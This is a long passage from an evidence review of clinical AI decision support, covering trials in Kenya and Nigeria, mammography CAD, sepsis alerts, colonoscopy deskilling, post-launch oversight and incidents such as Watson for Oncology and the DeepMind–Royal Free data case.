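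Earlier use of the tool may have narrowed the difference too. The trial began in the same network four days after the quality-improvement study ended, so some clinical officers in the comparison group had probably already used AI Consult. During that study, clinicians with access learned to avoid some errors before any alert appeared. The share of their visits in which the first check in any category came back red fell from 45% to 35%.

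### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

More patients had treatment failures with AI Consult than without it, yet the adjusted result leans in its favour. This can happen when the two groups are spread differently across clinics with different failure rates. In this invented example, AI lowers the failure rate by a fifth at both clinics.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
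|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) |

The totals make AI look harmful because most patients in the AI group went to clinic A, where failures are more common with or without AI. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion.

The real trial had the same kind of imbalance because the researchers randomised clinical officers, who see different numbers of patients at different clinics. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients with AI Consult and 401 without it, while Pipeline contributed 90 with it and 585 without it. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman than at clinics like Pipeline, the raw totals would make AI Consult look worse than it was.

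The adjusted figure, which was the trial's main analysis, is the better estimate, but it depends on a statistical model. The adjustment for clinical officers relies most on the model's assumptions, because each officer worked either with AI Consult or without it, and the model has to separate the officer's effect on the failure rate from the software's. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult, but they are not independent, because the model uses data from other clinics in estimating each clinic's result.

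News coverage can give readers opposite impressions of the result. The University of Birmingham's announcement gives the raw failure rates of 2.2% and 2.0%, whereas Michigan Public reports "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. The 23% is the adjusted reduction in the odds of failure, although the number of failures was higher with AI Consult.

### Red alerts that clinicians did not act on

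The trial's physician panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. It rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.2% as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate, and the rest as neutral. The panel then judged whether the clinician's response to each alert was justified.

| Clinician's response | Alerts | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully followed the advice | 195 | 180 | 15 |
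| Partly followed it | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 | 214 |
| Total | 1,000 | 284 | 716 |

Clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of the advice, and the panel judged 71.6% of their responses (716 cases) unjustified. In 701 of these, the clinician had followed the advice only partly or not at all. At most 15 involved following the advice too readily, which is the usual concern about automation bias. Clinician review failed here mostly because clinicians did not use good advice.

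This helps explain why AI Consult had so little effect on patients. Penda added no incentives to use it during the trial, although the earlier study had shown that coaching made a large difference to how often clinicians acted on alerts.

The 71.6% may overstate the problem, however. The panel almost always rejected partial responses, even though a clinician who takes the most important of three suggestions may have done enough. It also worked from the written record, and clinicians can have good reasons for their decisions that the record or the software doesn't reflect. In Korom and colleagues' survey, one clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting everything. Advice can also be safe but add nothing. Njeri told Michigan Public that she finds about half of the recommendations helpful and that the rest are seldom wrong.

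Clinicians also follow some bad advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, when clinicians still had to press a button to get advice. In 62% of cases, clinicians changed nothing in response. Physicians judged that 115 of the responses (7.8%) contained a harmful recommendation, most often an inappropriate medicine. Clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful recommendation in 67 of those cases. The clinicians' original notes raised a safety concern in 547 records, but the advice led them to reduce the risk in only 118 of these.

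Clinicians adopted more than half of the harmful recommendations, while the advice reduced only about a fifth of the risks already in their notes. The comparison is imperfect because a reviewer probably notices a harmful suggestion more easily once it is in the final plan. Follow-up reviews found that none of the harmful recommendations had injured a patient. Still, clinicians who use little of the advice overall may follow the dangerous parts.

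### The Nigerian study: two plans for every patient

Both Penda studies judged quality mainly from written notes. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a working paper that has not been peer-reviewed, added the opinion of a physician who had examined the same patient. The study took place at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, where 21 community health workers saw 660 patients between January and May 2025. Each visit went as follows:

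1. The health worker examined the patient and wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions.
2. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it.
3. A physician examined the patient independently, wrote another plan and provided the actual treatment.
4. Researchers offered patients with relevant symptoms tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia, if the physician hadn't already ordered them.
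5. The physician looked at the test results, then rated the health worker's two plans without being told which one the model had influenced.

Because the same person wrote both plans for the same patient, differences between patients or between health workers can't explain the results. The design's weakness is that the health workers' plans had no consequences. The researchers chose this for ethical reasons, but it gave the health workers less reason to check the advice carefully than they would have in ordinary work.

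The health workers reported after 95% of visits that the advice had helped them provide better care, and they changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. The on-site physicians, however, saw little improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the advice reduced this by less than one percentage point. It reduced the share of plans with a missing medicine by 2.5 percentage points, from 38%, but increased the number of tests that the physicians considered useless. The advice may have prevented a few of the most harmful plans, but chance could explain that result.

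The laboratory results were also mixed. The advice led health workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that was positive. In that case, the model had correctly advised confirming a positive test before giving the drug, but the health worker dropped the test and kept the drug. The advice also added 27 anaemia tests and 15 urine tests, and each set found one case. The added anaemia tests were poorly targeted, since about 11% of all patients with relevant symptoms had anaemia. Treatment for the three conditions did not measurably improve.

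Academic physicians from Kano's university and teaching hospital, who saw only the written records, reached a more favourable verdict. Two of them rated each of 59 patients' plans, which the on-site physicians also rated.

| | Academic reviewers | On-site physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Original plans with an error | 63% | 93% |
| Change after the advice | 16 points fewer | 4 points fewer (could be chance) |
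| Revised plan judged less harmful | 38% | 34% |
| Original plan judged less harmful | 13% | 41% |

Abaluck and colleagues chose these 59 because the on-site physicians had rated the original plan very harmful or had seen a large change after the advice. The figures therefore don't describe typical patients, but this selection can't explain why two groups of physicians disagreed so much about the same plans.

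### Which advice the health workers followed

The model suggested 3.8 changes per patient on average. GPT-5 classified 53% of these as bringing the health worker's plan closer to the on-site physician's, 35% as moving it further away, and the rest as unclear. Health workers made about a third of the suggested changes. The table, calculated from the researchers' averages, shows how well they chose which changes to make.

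| Kind of suggestion | Followed if it moved the plan closer to the physician's | Followed if it moved the plan further away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All suggestions | 37% | 34% |

The health workers had some ability to recognise a good prescription but almost none to recognise a useful test. Overall, they followed helpful suggestions only slightly more often than unhelpful ones. If the physician's plan counts as correct, their reliance on correct advice was 37% and their resistance to wrong advice was 66%. These add up to about 1.04, barely above the 1 expected if they had chosen at random, so their review could do little to improve on the advice.

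To test whether poor notes had caused the model's poor advice, Abaluck and colleagues gave it the physician's description of each patient's symptoms instead of the health worker's. Its suggestions about laboratory tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's. Missing information therefore explains only a small part of the problem.

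### What chart review can measure

Reviewers who have only the written record can't detect a symptom that nobody asked about or tell whether the patient would accept the treatment. A language model that checks notes has the same limits, so its advice can fill the gaps a reviewer would notice while leaving these hidden ones in place. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so a more complete note did not necessarily reflect better thinking.

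Korom and colleagues recognised a form of this problem. When they had GPT-4.1 rate the notes, it found 22% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, while the physicians found 13% fewer. One explanation they suggest is that a language model was rating notes that clinicians had written to satisfy another language model.

The Kenyan trial also produced evidence of a gap between clinicians' notes and their actions. Reviewers preferred the treatment plans written with AI Consult, but the two groups were similar on the specific decisions researchers tracked. With AI Consult, 42% of feverish patients received the right decision about antibiotics, compared with 46% without it. Of patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, 17% started treatment with AI Consult and 24% without it. These figures come from a few hundred patients at most, so the trial could have missed a real improvement, but there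 was no sign of one.

Direct examination is not a perfect standard either. In Nigeria, much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic reviewers thought these patients would benefit from the extra care the model recommended, and the on-site physicians expected less from it. The academics had four more years of specialist training and may have been right about the long-term risk, or the on-site physicians may have learned from talking to patients that they were unlikely to keep taking the tablets. The on-site physicians also ordered no test for nearly all the patients who turned out to have anaemia, so a plan that differs from theirs is not always worse.

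Patients' behaviour is also a poor guide to quality. In the quality-improvement study, 7.9% of patients who raters thought had received inappropriate medicines later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Some patients were probably satisfied because they got a drug they wanted. A 14-day follow-up would also miss nearly all the benefit of treating high blood pressure.

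Chart review is therefore good evidence that clinicians recorded more and wrote plans closer to guidelines, but weaker evidence that patients got the right diagnosis. The 16% reduction in diagnostic errors at Penda is best understood as a reduction in errors visible in the notes, and wrong diagnoses may well have fallen by less. The same caution applies to the red alerts, because the panel judged from the record that 92% of the advice was safe. In Nigeria, where a physician had examined each patient, a third of the model's suggestions went against that physician's plan. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the tools and standards differed. A hospital could measure how much the review method affects the results by having a second clinician examine a random sample of patients.

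### Other trials and a hospital-wide launch

Most other recent studies of language models in live care provide little evidence on whether clinicians make better decisions. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes in neurosurgical consultations*, reports that patients who received a plain-language summary before seeing a neurosurgeon rated the conversation more highly, which is a useful result about communication rather than clinicians' decisions.

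Studies of hospital launches mostly measure use. Griot and colleagues report that after the pilot at Saint-Luc in Brussels, the hospital opened its chart assistant to all clinicians, and 1,028 people had 14,910 conversations with it in five months. More than half of the clinicians used it at least weekly. Regular use suggests that they found it convenient, but not necessarily that it improved their decisions. The Nigerian health workers were also enthusiastic about advice that barely improved their plans, according to the physicians who examined their patients.

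## Long-term records of decision support in use

Trials of decision support are usually short. The randomised trial in Kenya enrolled patients for about three months and followed each for 14 days. Over several years, clinicians get used to a tool, and new colleagues arrive who have never worked without it. Researchers can study these changes in the records that hospitals and disease registries already keep. Those records also cover far more patients than most trials, including patients at ordinary clinics that would not join one.

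The drawback is that nobody assigned the software at random. Clinics that buy it may also have newer X-ray machines or more specialised radiologists, so their patients might have done better even without it. Researchers call this confounding. They can adjust for recorded differences, such as patients' ages, but not for unrecorded ones. Comparing one clinic before and after it installs the software removes some confounding but adds another kind, because staff, patients and equipment also change over time.

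### Computer-aided detection in American mammography

The longest record is of computer-aided detection (CAD), older software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The FDA approved it in 1998, but by 2001 radiologists were using it for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare, the government insurance for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) recount this history in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* and put the national cost of CAD at over $400 million a year.

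Fenton, Taplin and Carney published the first large registry study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007. It covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven facilities started using CAD during that time, which allowed a before-and-after comparison. The first two rows of results come from NEJM Clinician.

| Seven facilities that adopted CAD | Before | After |
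|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The drop in specificity means about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer. According to NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), 20% more women had a biopsy. The researchers estimated that each additional cancer found through CAD came with 156 false recalls and 14 unnecessary biopsies. This estimate assumes that the tiny rise in detection was real.

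Seven facilities is a small sample, and their radiologists were new to the software. Gromet's group found instead that CAD raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice*, by Fenton, Abraham and colleagues (2011), again found lower specificity with CAD and about the same sensitivity for invasive cancer, as Yee reports in *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*.

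*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a randomised trial of 31,057 women, tested whether one reader with CAD could match two readers. That comparison could not settle the American dispute. Gromet considered double reading unaffordable for most practices, so an American clinic needed to know whether its single reader would do better with CAD than without it.

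Lehman and colleagues answered several of the objections by studying 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. They adjusted for the women's ages and other characteristics, and linked the mammograms to tumour registries to find cancers diagnosed within a year.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all radiologists | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity, all radiologists | 91.6% | 91.4% |
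| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Sensitivity, 107 radiologists who read both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |
| Specificity, the same 107 radiologists | 90.7% | 89.6% |

Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference, so inexperience with the software doesn't explain the result. The only increase was in detected cancers confined to the milk ducts, from 0.9 to 1.2 per 1,000, and some of those would never have become dangerous.

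The fourth row is the most worrying, because the same radiologists missed more cancers with CAD than without it, but it is also the least certain. These radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD, which would include about 230 cancers at the study's overall cancer rate. They may also have been working at different clinics, with different patients, when they read without CAD. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup, but they cite an earlier experiment in which radiologists were less likely to act on a visible growth if CAD had left it unmarked. The later eye-tracking study found the same kind of omission error.

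Confounding could explain any one of these comparisons, but it explains all of them less convincingly because the study designs differed. The 2007 study compared facilities before and after adoption, while the 2015 study compared radiologists with each other and with themselves. A large benefit would have gone undetected only if a different bias had cancelled it out each time.

### How the older software differed from current tools

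Radiologists generally looked at CAD's marks after reading the mammogram themselves, according to *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*. The software was meant as a second check. In the MASAI trial, by contrast, the software's risk score also determined how many radiologists read each examination.

CAD also produced far too many false marks. In the most optimistic estimate that Lehman and colleagues discuss, it finds one otherwise missed cancer in every 1,000 women. Radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to benefit from that one correct mark.

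The setting was also different. American radiologists in the 2015 study raised a false alarm for more than 8% of women without cancer, compared with 1.5% in MASAI. (The two studies' sensitivities aren't comparable, because MASAI counted cancers that appeared over a longer period.) The failure of CAD is therefore weak evidence against current mammography software, which has done better in a study with a much stronger design.

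The history of computer-aided detection (CAD) is stronger evidence about how hospitals adopt software. Early laboratory studies reported that CAD had high sensitivity, and regulators approved it and insurers paid for it years before anyone had measured its effect across ordinary clinics. In a 2015 editorial, Fenton argued that Medicare should stop paying for it (Imaging Technology News, 2015). Today's AI devices could also be approved and paid for before their effect is measured. TechTarget reports that radiology accounts for 78% of the AI devices the FDA has cleared, but researchers could link only 1% of those radiology devices to a registered prospective trial. The researchers recommend that insurers tie payment to demonstrated clinical benefit.

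### Alerts that clinicians stop answering

Radiologists can look at a mark on a mammogram when they are ready, whereas an alert about a drug or possible sepsis often interrupts other work. Clinicians override an alert when they dismiss it or carry on despite it. Alert fatigue is clinicians' tendency to respond less and less to alerts after many have turned out to be false or irrelevant.

Low response rates are common. In Kouri and colleagues' review, clinicians used decision support about a third of the time. Response rates for sepsis alarms can be even lower. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged 13% of the Epic sepsis model's alerts in 2023, and attributes the low rate to workload and alert fatigue as much as to the model.

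A 13% acknowledgment rate is hard to interpret by itself. At Michigan, only 12% of the model's alarms were true. If staff elsewhere faced similar alarms and acknowledged exactly the right ones, 13% would be close to ideal. If they chose at random, they would acknowledge only 13% of the true alarms, and since the model caught only a third of sepsis cases, about 4% of patients with sepsis would have an acknowledged alarm. Staff can also treat a patient without clicking on the alert. A hospital therefore needs to know how often clinicians dismiss true alarms, which a simple override rate doesn't measure. Override rates for drug alerts have the same limitation, because a doctor may override an alert knowing that the patient has safely taken both drugs for years.

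Clinicians do better than random choice, but false alarms push them towards it. If 12% of sepsis alarms are true, a new doctor who investigates every alarm has a 28% chance of finding that the first ten are all false. Only about one Michigan alarm in 38 could have sped up a patient's treatment, so a doctor who investigated 38 alarms would have about a 36% chance of finding none that could have done so.

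Dismissing an alert saves time and is usually correct, so the habit gets stronger. A true alarm looks much the same as a false one until someone examines the patient, so a doctor who has learned to dismiss alerts quickly will dismiss both. Adding more alerts can therefore lead doctors to miss more cases, even if the model's sensitivity rises.

### Prompt responses to TREWS alerts

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore, is the best-known attempt to make sepsis alerts more useful. Its developers worked with nurses and intensive care doctors to fit it into their routines. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes how, at one 285-bed hospital, TREWS replaced a rule that produced a pop-up whenever a patient met a few standard criteria.

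In 2022, Adams and colleagues published a study of TREWS that covered more than 590,000 patient encounters at several hospitals. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. That review attributes the difference to prompt action. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* goes further and calls the study a trial that showed reduced mortality.

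The study didn't randomise how quickly clinicians responded, though, and their speed may have depended on the patient. Suppose that 10% of sepsis patients with typical symptoms die and 20% of those with vague symptoms die, and that the speed of the response makes no difference. Doctors recognise typical cases sooner, so two-thirds of the patients who get a prompt response are typical, compared with one-third of the others. Mortality is then 13.3% in the prompt group and 16.7% in the other. Even though faster responses have no effect in this example, the gap is 3.3 points, the same as in the study.

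Adjusting for recorded measurements such as blood pressure can reduce this kind of bias, but it can't account for how ill a patient looked or how busy the ward was. A ward that is too busy to answer alerts may also give worse care in other ways. If a patient dies before anyone answers an alert, the death can also count against slow responses, even when a quick one would have come too late.

The comparison could also understate the benefit, because if doctors hurry to the patients who look sickest, the prompt group will have more deaths. The direction of the bias is hard to know in advance, which is a good reason not to treat 3.3 points as the number of lives saved.

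TREWS was running for both groups, and some patients in the prompt group would have received antibiotics just as early without an alert. The result therefore supports answering TREWS alerts quickly, but even with perfect adjustment it would be less direct evidence that a hospital should install TREWS. A trial that switched the system on in randomly chosen wards or hospitals would test whether installing it helps patients.

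*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pools 18 studies of emergency departments that used an alert system. The risk of death was 19% lower with alerts (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%), so if 15 in 100 patients would have died without them, about 12 would die with them. Admissions to intensive care did not clearly differ.

This is encouraging, but alerts can change who gets a diagnosis. If a new system leads doctors to label more mild infections as sepsis, the death rate among sepsis patients falls even if the same number of people die. Hospitals also tend to train staff when they launch an alert, and the kidney disease trial in Beijing showed how much care can improve after training, with or without software.

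### Colonoscopy without AI after working with it

Deskilling is the loss of unaided ability after a period of working with automated help, so it can only appear over time. It matters for oversight because a clinician who can no longer find a polyp without help is less able to notice when the software misses one.

The most cited evidence is a Polish study that Budzyń and colleagues published in 2025, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI in the periods before and after their centres introduced it. Sánchez reports that the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%.

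The drop is large, but the study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI. Patients or workloads may have changed between the two periods. Once AI was available, someone also had to decide which patients to examine without it. If those patients were less likely to have adenomas, detection would have fallen without any loss of skill. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that other studies need to test.

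A plausible explanation is that doctors who come to rely on the software's highlighted boxes search less thoroughly when there are none. An eye-tracking study found that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when the software is on.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a replication. At three Norwegian clinics, thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in a fixed order, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven of the doctors were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before, and the other six had done more. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

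| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on, but neither group did significantly better or worse after it was turned off than before it was turned on. The inexperienced doctors' apparent improvement almost disappeared in an analysis that allowed for differences between individual doctors. The three with the lowest detection rates at the start performed few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's raw average.

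For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the last phase and the first was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). By a rough calculation, that interval is compatible with anything from a fall to 23% to a rise to 31%. A fall as steep as the Polish one would give an odds ratio of about 0.73, just below the confidence interval. The Norwegian data therefore make a lasting loss of that size unlikely, but they do not rule out a smaller one. Three of the six experienced doctors got worse and three got better.

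The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the software is gone. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to a hospital that uses AI every day and loses it for an afternoon because of a technical fault.

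Another explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never depended on the software and paid it little attention, so they had little to lose when it was removed. It did not improve their detection while it was on, and some found its sound signal disturbing.

The results for inexperienced doctors are harder to interpret because these doctors may still have been learning. On average, their last phase came about 17 months after their first, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden some harm from AI. However, they may have had little left to learn, since Pedersen and colleagues cite evidence that detection levels off after about 300 colonoscopies. Four of the seven also performed fewer than 90 procedures in the last phase, and one of them performed only 14.

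Other studies offer some reassurance. Pedersen and colleagues report that Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after AI was introduced and found no decline in detection without it. In such a long study, it is also hard to separate the effect of AI from that of practice. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, concluded that doctors who trained with AI later did better on quality measures. Their study was retrospective and covered only six doctors.

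Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving AI priority for trainees, who benefit most while using it. The evidence for that benefit is good, but a hospital that follows the advice would be wise to keep measuring how trainees perform without AI.

### Clinician oversight after launch

Hospitals can notice deskilling, ignored alerts or a worsening model only if someone keeps monitoring the system after launch. This monitoring is different from human-in-the-loop review, in which a clinician, such as a radiologist, checks every score. A hospital can have that review without anyone counting how often the checks fail.

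In the blog post *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, Yesil (2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. The post doesn't name the review, so the review's methods are hard to check.

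Yesil's claim that oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live" goes well beyond that finding, because a paper can omit a committee that meets every month. Reporting guidelines typically set a minimum level of detail, as Evans (2026) explains, so researchers can follow one exactly and still omit anything it doesn't require.

Many studies also end too early to show long-term performance. Of 20 studies in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, only two looked at how a system performed beyond its initial deployment.

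The lack of any mention in the 12 papers is stronger evidence that such mechanisms are rare if researchers usually report them. Suppose half of all projects have one. If researchers mention it half of the time, the chance that none of the 12 papers would mention one is about 3%, so the lack of mentions would be good evidence that fewer than half of projects have one. If they mention it one time in five, the chance is 28%, and the evidence is weak. Even with perfect reporting, finding none in 12 papers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 22%, assuming that the 12 are typical.

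*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that 58.1% of hospitals in a national American survey monitored their AI after launch in 2024, though most of these did not check continuously for data drift. Monitoring can mean that a technician looks at a dashboard, so the figure doesn't show how many hospitals involve clinicians.

The finding about the 12 studies still matters because a hospital that wants to copy a successful deployment can't learn from the papers how to oversee it. Stanford's account of ChatEHR is more useful for this because it explains how staff sample the logs and collect clinicians' ratings.

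Good records also have to exist before anyone plans a study. Researchers could test CAD because breast-screening registries had recorded whether the radiologist used it for each mammogram, and could link that record to later cancers. A hospital can't test its own software this way unless it logs, for each patient, whether clinicians saw the advice and what they decided.

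## Incident reports, and surveys of use outside approved systems

Where hospitals have kept no such logs, much of what we know about failures comes from public scandals, reports to regulators and surveys. A well-documented case proves that a failure can happen and often shows how. Such cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because nobody counts the times a similar system worked. Ten reports of harm could come from a hundred uses or from ten million. Surveys can give rates among the people who answered, but they rely on clinicians' own accounts, and a clinician may not admit to breaking a rule or may not know that it exists.

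### Watson for Oncology and its invented patients

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended treatments for individual cancer patients. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York agreed in 2012 to train it, and by 2018 IBM said 230 hospitals were using it. The main evidence about its faults comes from two slide presentations that the deputy health chief of IBM's Watson Health division gave in June and July 2017. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) describes parts of them.

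According to the slides, one or two doctors trained the system for each type of cancer, using "synthetic" cases they had made up. There were 635 cases for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian cancer, and nobody had consulted a statistician about how many were needed. The software therefore learned a few specialists' preferences, which sometimes differed from national guidelines. Doctors in other countries complained that its advice often didn't suit their patients.

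In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab carries a warning that it can cause fatal bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this was a system test, not advice about a real patient. STAT found no mention of harm to patients in the slides. Fortune (2018) restated this as "no patients were harmed", which doesn't follow from the slides.

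IBM told Fortune that the report was not "an accurate or timely representation" and told STAT that it had released 11 updates in the past year. Memorial Sloan Kettering defended the invented cases, arguing that old records don't reflect the newest treatments. That is a reasonable argument for including some invented cases, but someone would still have to check that they resembled real patients.

The failure was in the boundary around approved data. A hospital can't judge whether a system's training data suit its patients if it has been misinformed about what the data were. IBM's product information from February 2017 referred to "thousands of historical cases", and an IBM executive said in 2018 that Watson had taken in all of the cancer center's data on past patients.

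Validation was weak too. IBM promoted studies of "concordance", or how often Watson agreed with oncologists, though it described them in its own slides as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". Even an unbiased concordance study would have shown little about Watson's value, because Watson could only correct oncologists' decisions when it disagreed with them.

Clinician review seems to have worked in the known cases. Doctors recognised bad recommendations and complained, and one at a Florida hospital told IBM, "We can't use it for most cases." But a doctor who accepted a bad recommendation would have had no reason to complain, so the complaints are no guide to how often review failed.

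### The Royal Free and DeepMind

In September 2015, the Royal Free hospital trust in London agreed to let DeepMind, Google's AI company, process about 1.6 million partial patient records. DeepMind was testing Streams, an app that checks test results for acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) and alerts a clinician. DeepMind described AI-powered alerts as something Streams might add later, though people often cite the case as an AI scandal.

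The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, ruled in July 2017 that the trust had broken the law. Its announcement, *Royal Free* (2017), says that patients "would not have reasonably expected" this use of their records. The trust had argued that patients had implicitly consented because the transfer was for their direct care. The ICO rejected this argument, as had the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of health data. ITPro's *Data guardian criticises DeepMind data sharing with NHS* quotes her letter, in which she concluded that the purpose of the transfer was to test the app.

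According to Inside Privacy, the ICO also found that the trust had not shown that it needed to share 1.6 million records, had not assessed the privacy risks beforehand, and had signed an agreement that did too little to limit what DeepMind received. The ICO did not fine the trust but asked it to establish a proper legal basis, explain how it would respect patients' confidentiality, complete a privacy assessment and commission an audit.

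The ICO later took a more favourable view of the quantity of data. In *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019), it reported that the trust had completed the actions and shown that clinical testing required large volumes of data to keep patients safe. The clearest failure in 2015 was therefore in the approval step, because nobody had properly justified the transfer before it happened or told the patients about it.

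Technical containment was not the main issue. In DeepMind's response, *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) wrote that nobody had raised concerns about the data's security. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists the seventh data protection principle, which covers security, among those allegedly breached. The two accounts are compatible if that alleged breach concerned the weak agreement, since neither describes a leak. Suleyman and King also admitted that DeepMind had underestimated the rules on patient data.

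The audit had proposed judging confidentiality by the clinician's conscience, whereas the ICO thought the accepted test was what patients would expect. The duty of confidence comes from common law, so the ICO had no power to settle the question, and it stayed open.

### Foresight: a secure environment and a disputed purpose

The dispute over Foresight arose despite much stronger technical containment. Foresight is a generative model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it inside NHS England's secure data environment, using records from about 57 million people in England with names and other identifying details removed. The model builds on Meta's Llama 2, but Meta had no access to the records, according to *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data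 of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025).

The objection came from a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP). Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports that the committee said nobody had told it that general practice records collected for COVID-19 research were being used to train an AI model. General practitioners are legally responsible for these records. RCGP (2025) said the committee had asked NHS England to pause the processing and refer itself to the ICO. NHS England paused the project in June 2025, and in July 2026 its *Foresight AI case study* still described the research as "currently paused".

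The dispute was over what the researchers could use the data for. ICT&health, a Dutch publication, reports that they were using Foresight only for COVID-19 research and believed that data-protection exemptions from the pandemic covered it. NHS England likewise describes the aim as predicting health outcomes after the pandemic. But NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, an announcement from a project partner, says the model could "transform patient care" by finding chances to intervene early, a use that goes well beyond COVID-19.

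A secure environment can control who sees the data and what leaves, but someone still has to decide whether a project is allowed. This decision is harder for a general model than for an ordinary study, because a model trained on whole medical histories could later predict almost any illness, while a table of COVID-19 deaths only covers those deaths. The committee questioned whether the project was lawful, but this is not a regulator's finding that it broke the law. Ball also reports experts' warning that records can identify people even without their names, which is a general risk and not a known leak from Foresight.

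### Adverse event reports and human reliance

American manufacturers and hospitals must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices to the FDA. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 about AI devices. Manufacturers or others had classified 857 of them as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. Neither report of a death indicated that the device was responsible.

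Two products account for 594 of the reports (63%). One is a laboratory machine that identifies microbes, and the other is a blood glucose meter with a phone app, sold directly to consumers. Neither is much like a mammogram score that a radiologist reviews. (Babic and colleagues also state that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but the four largest product categories in their table add up to only 82%.)

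Many reports lack basic facts, and those about AI devices lack more than others.

| Missing information | AI devices | Medical devices overall |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

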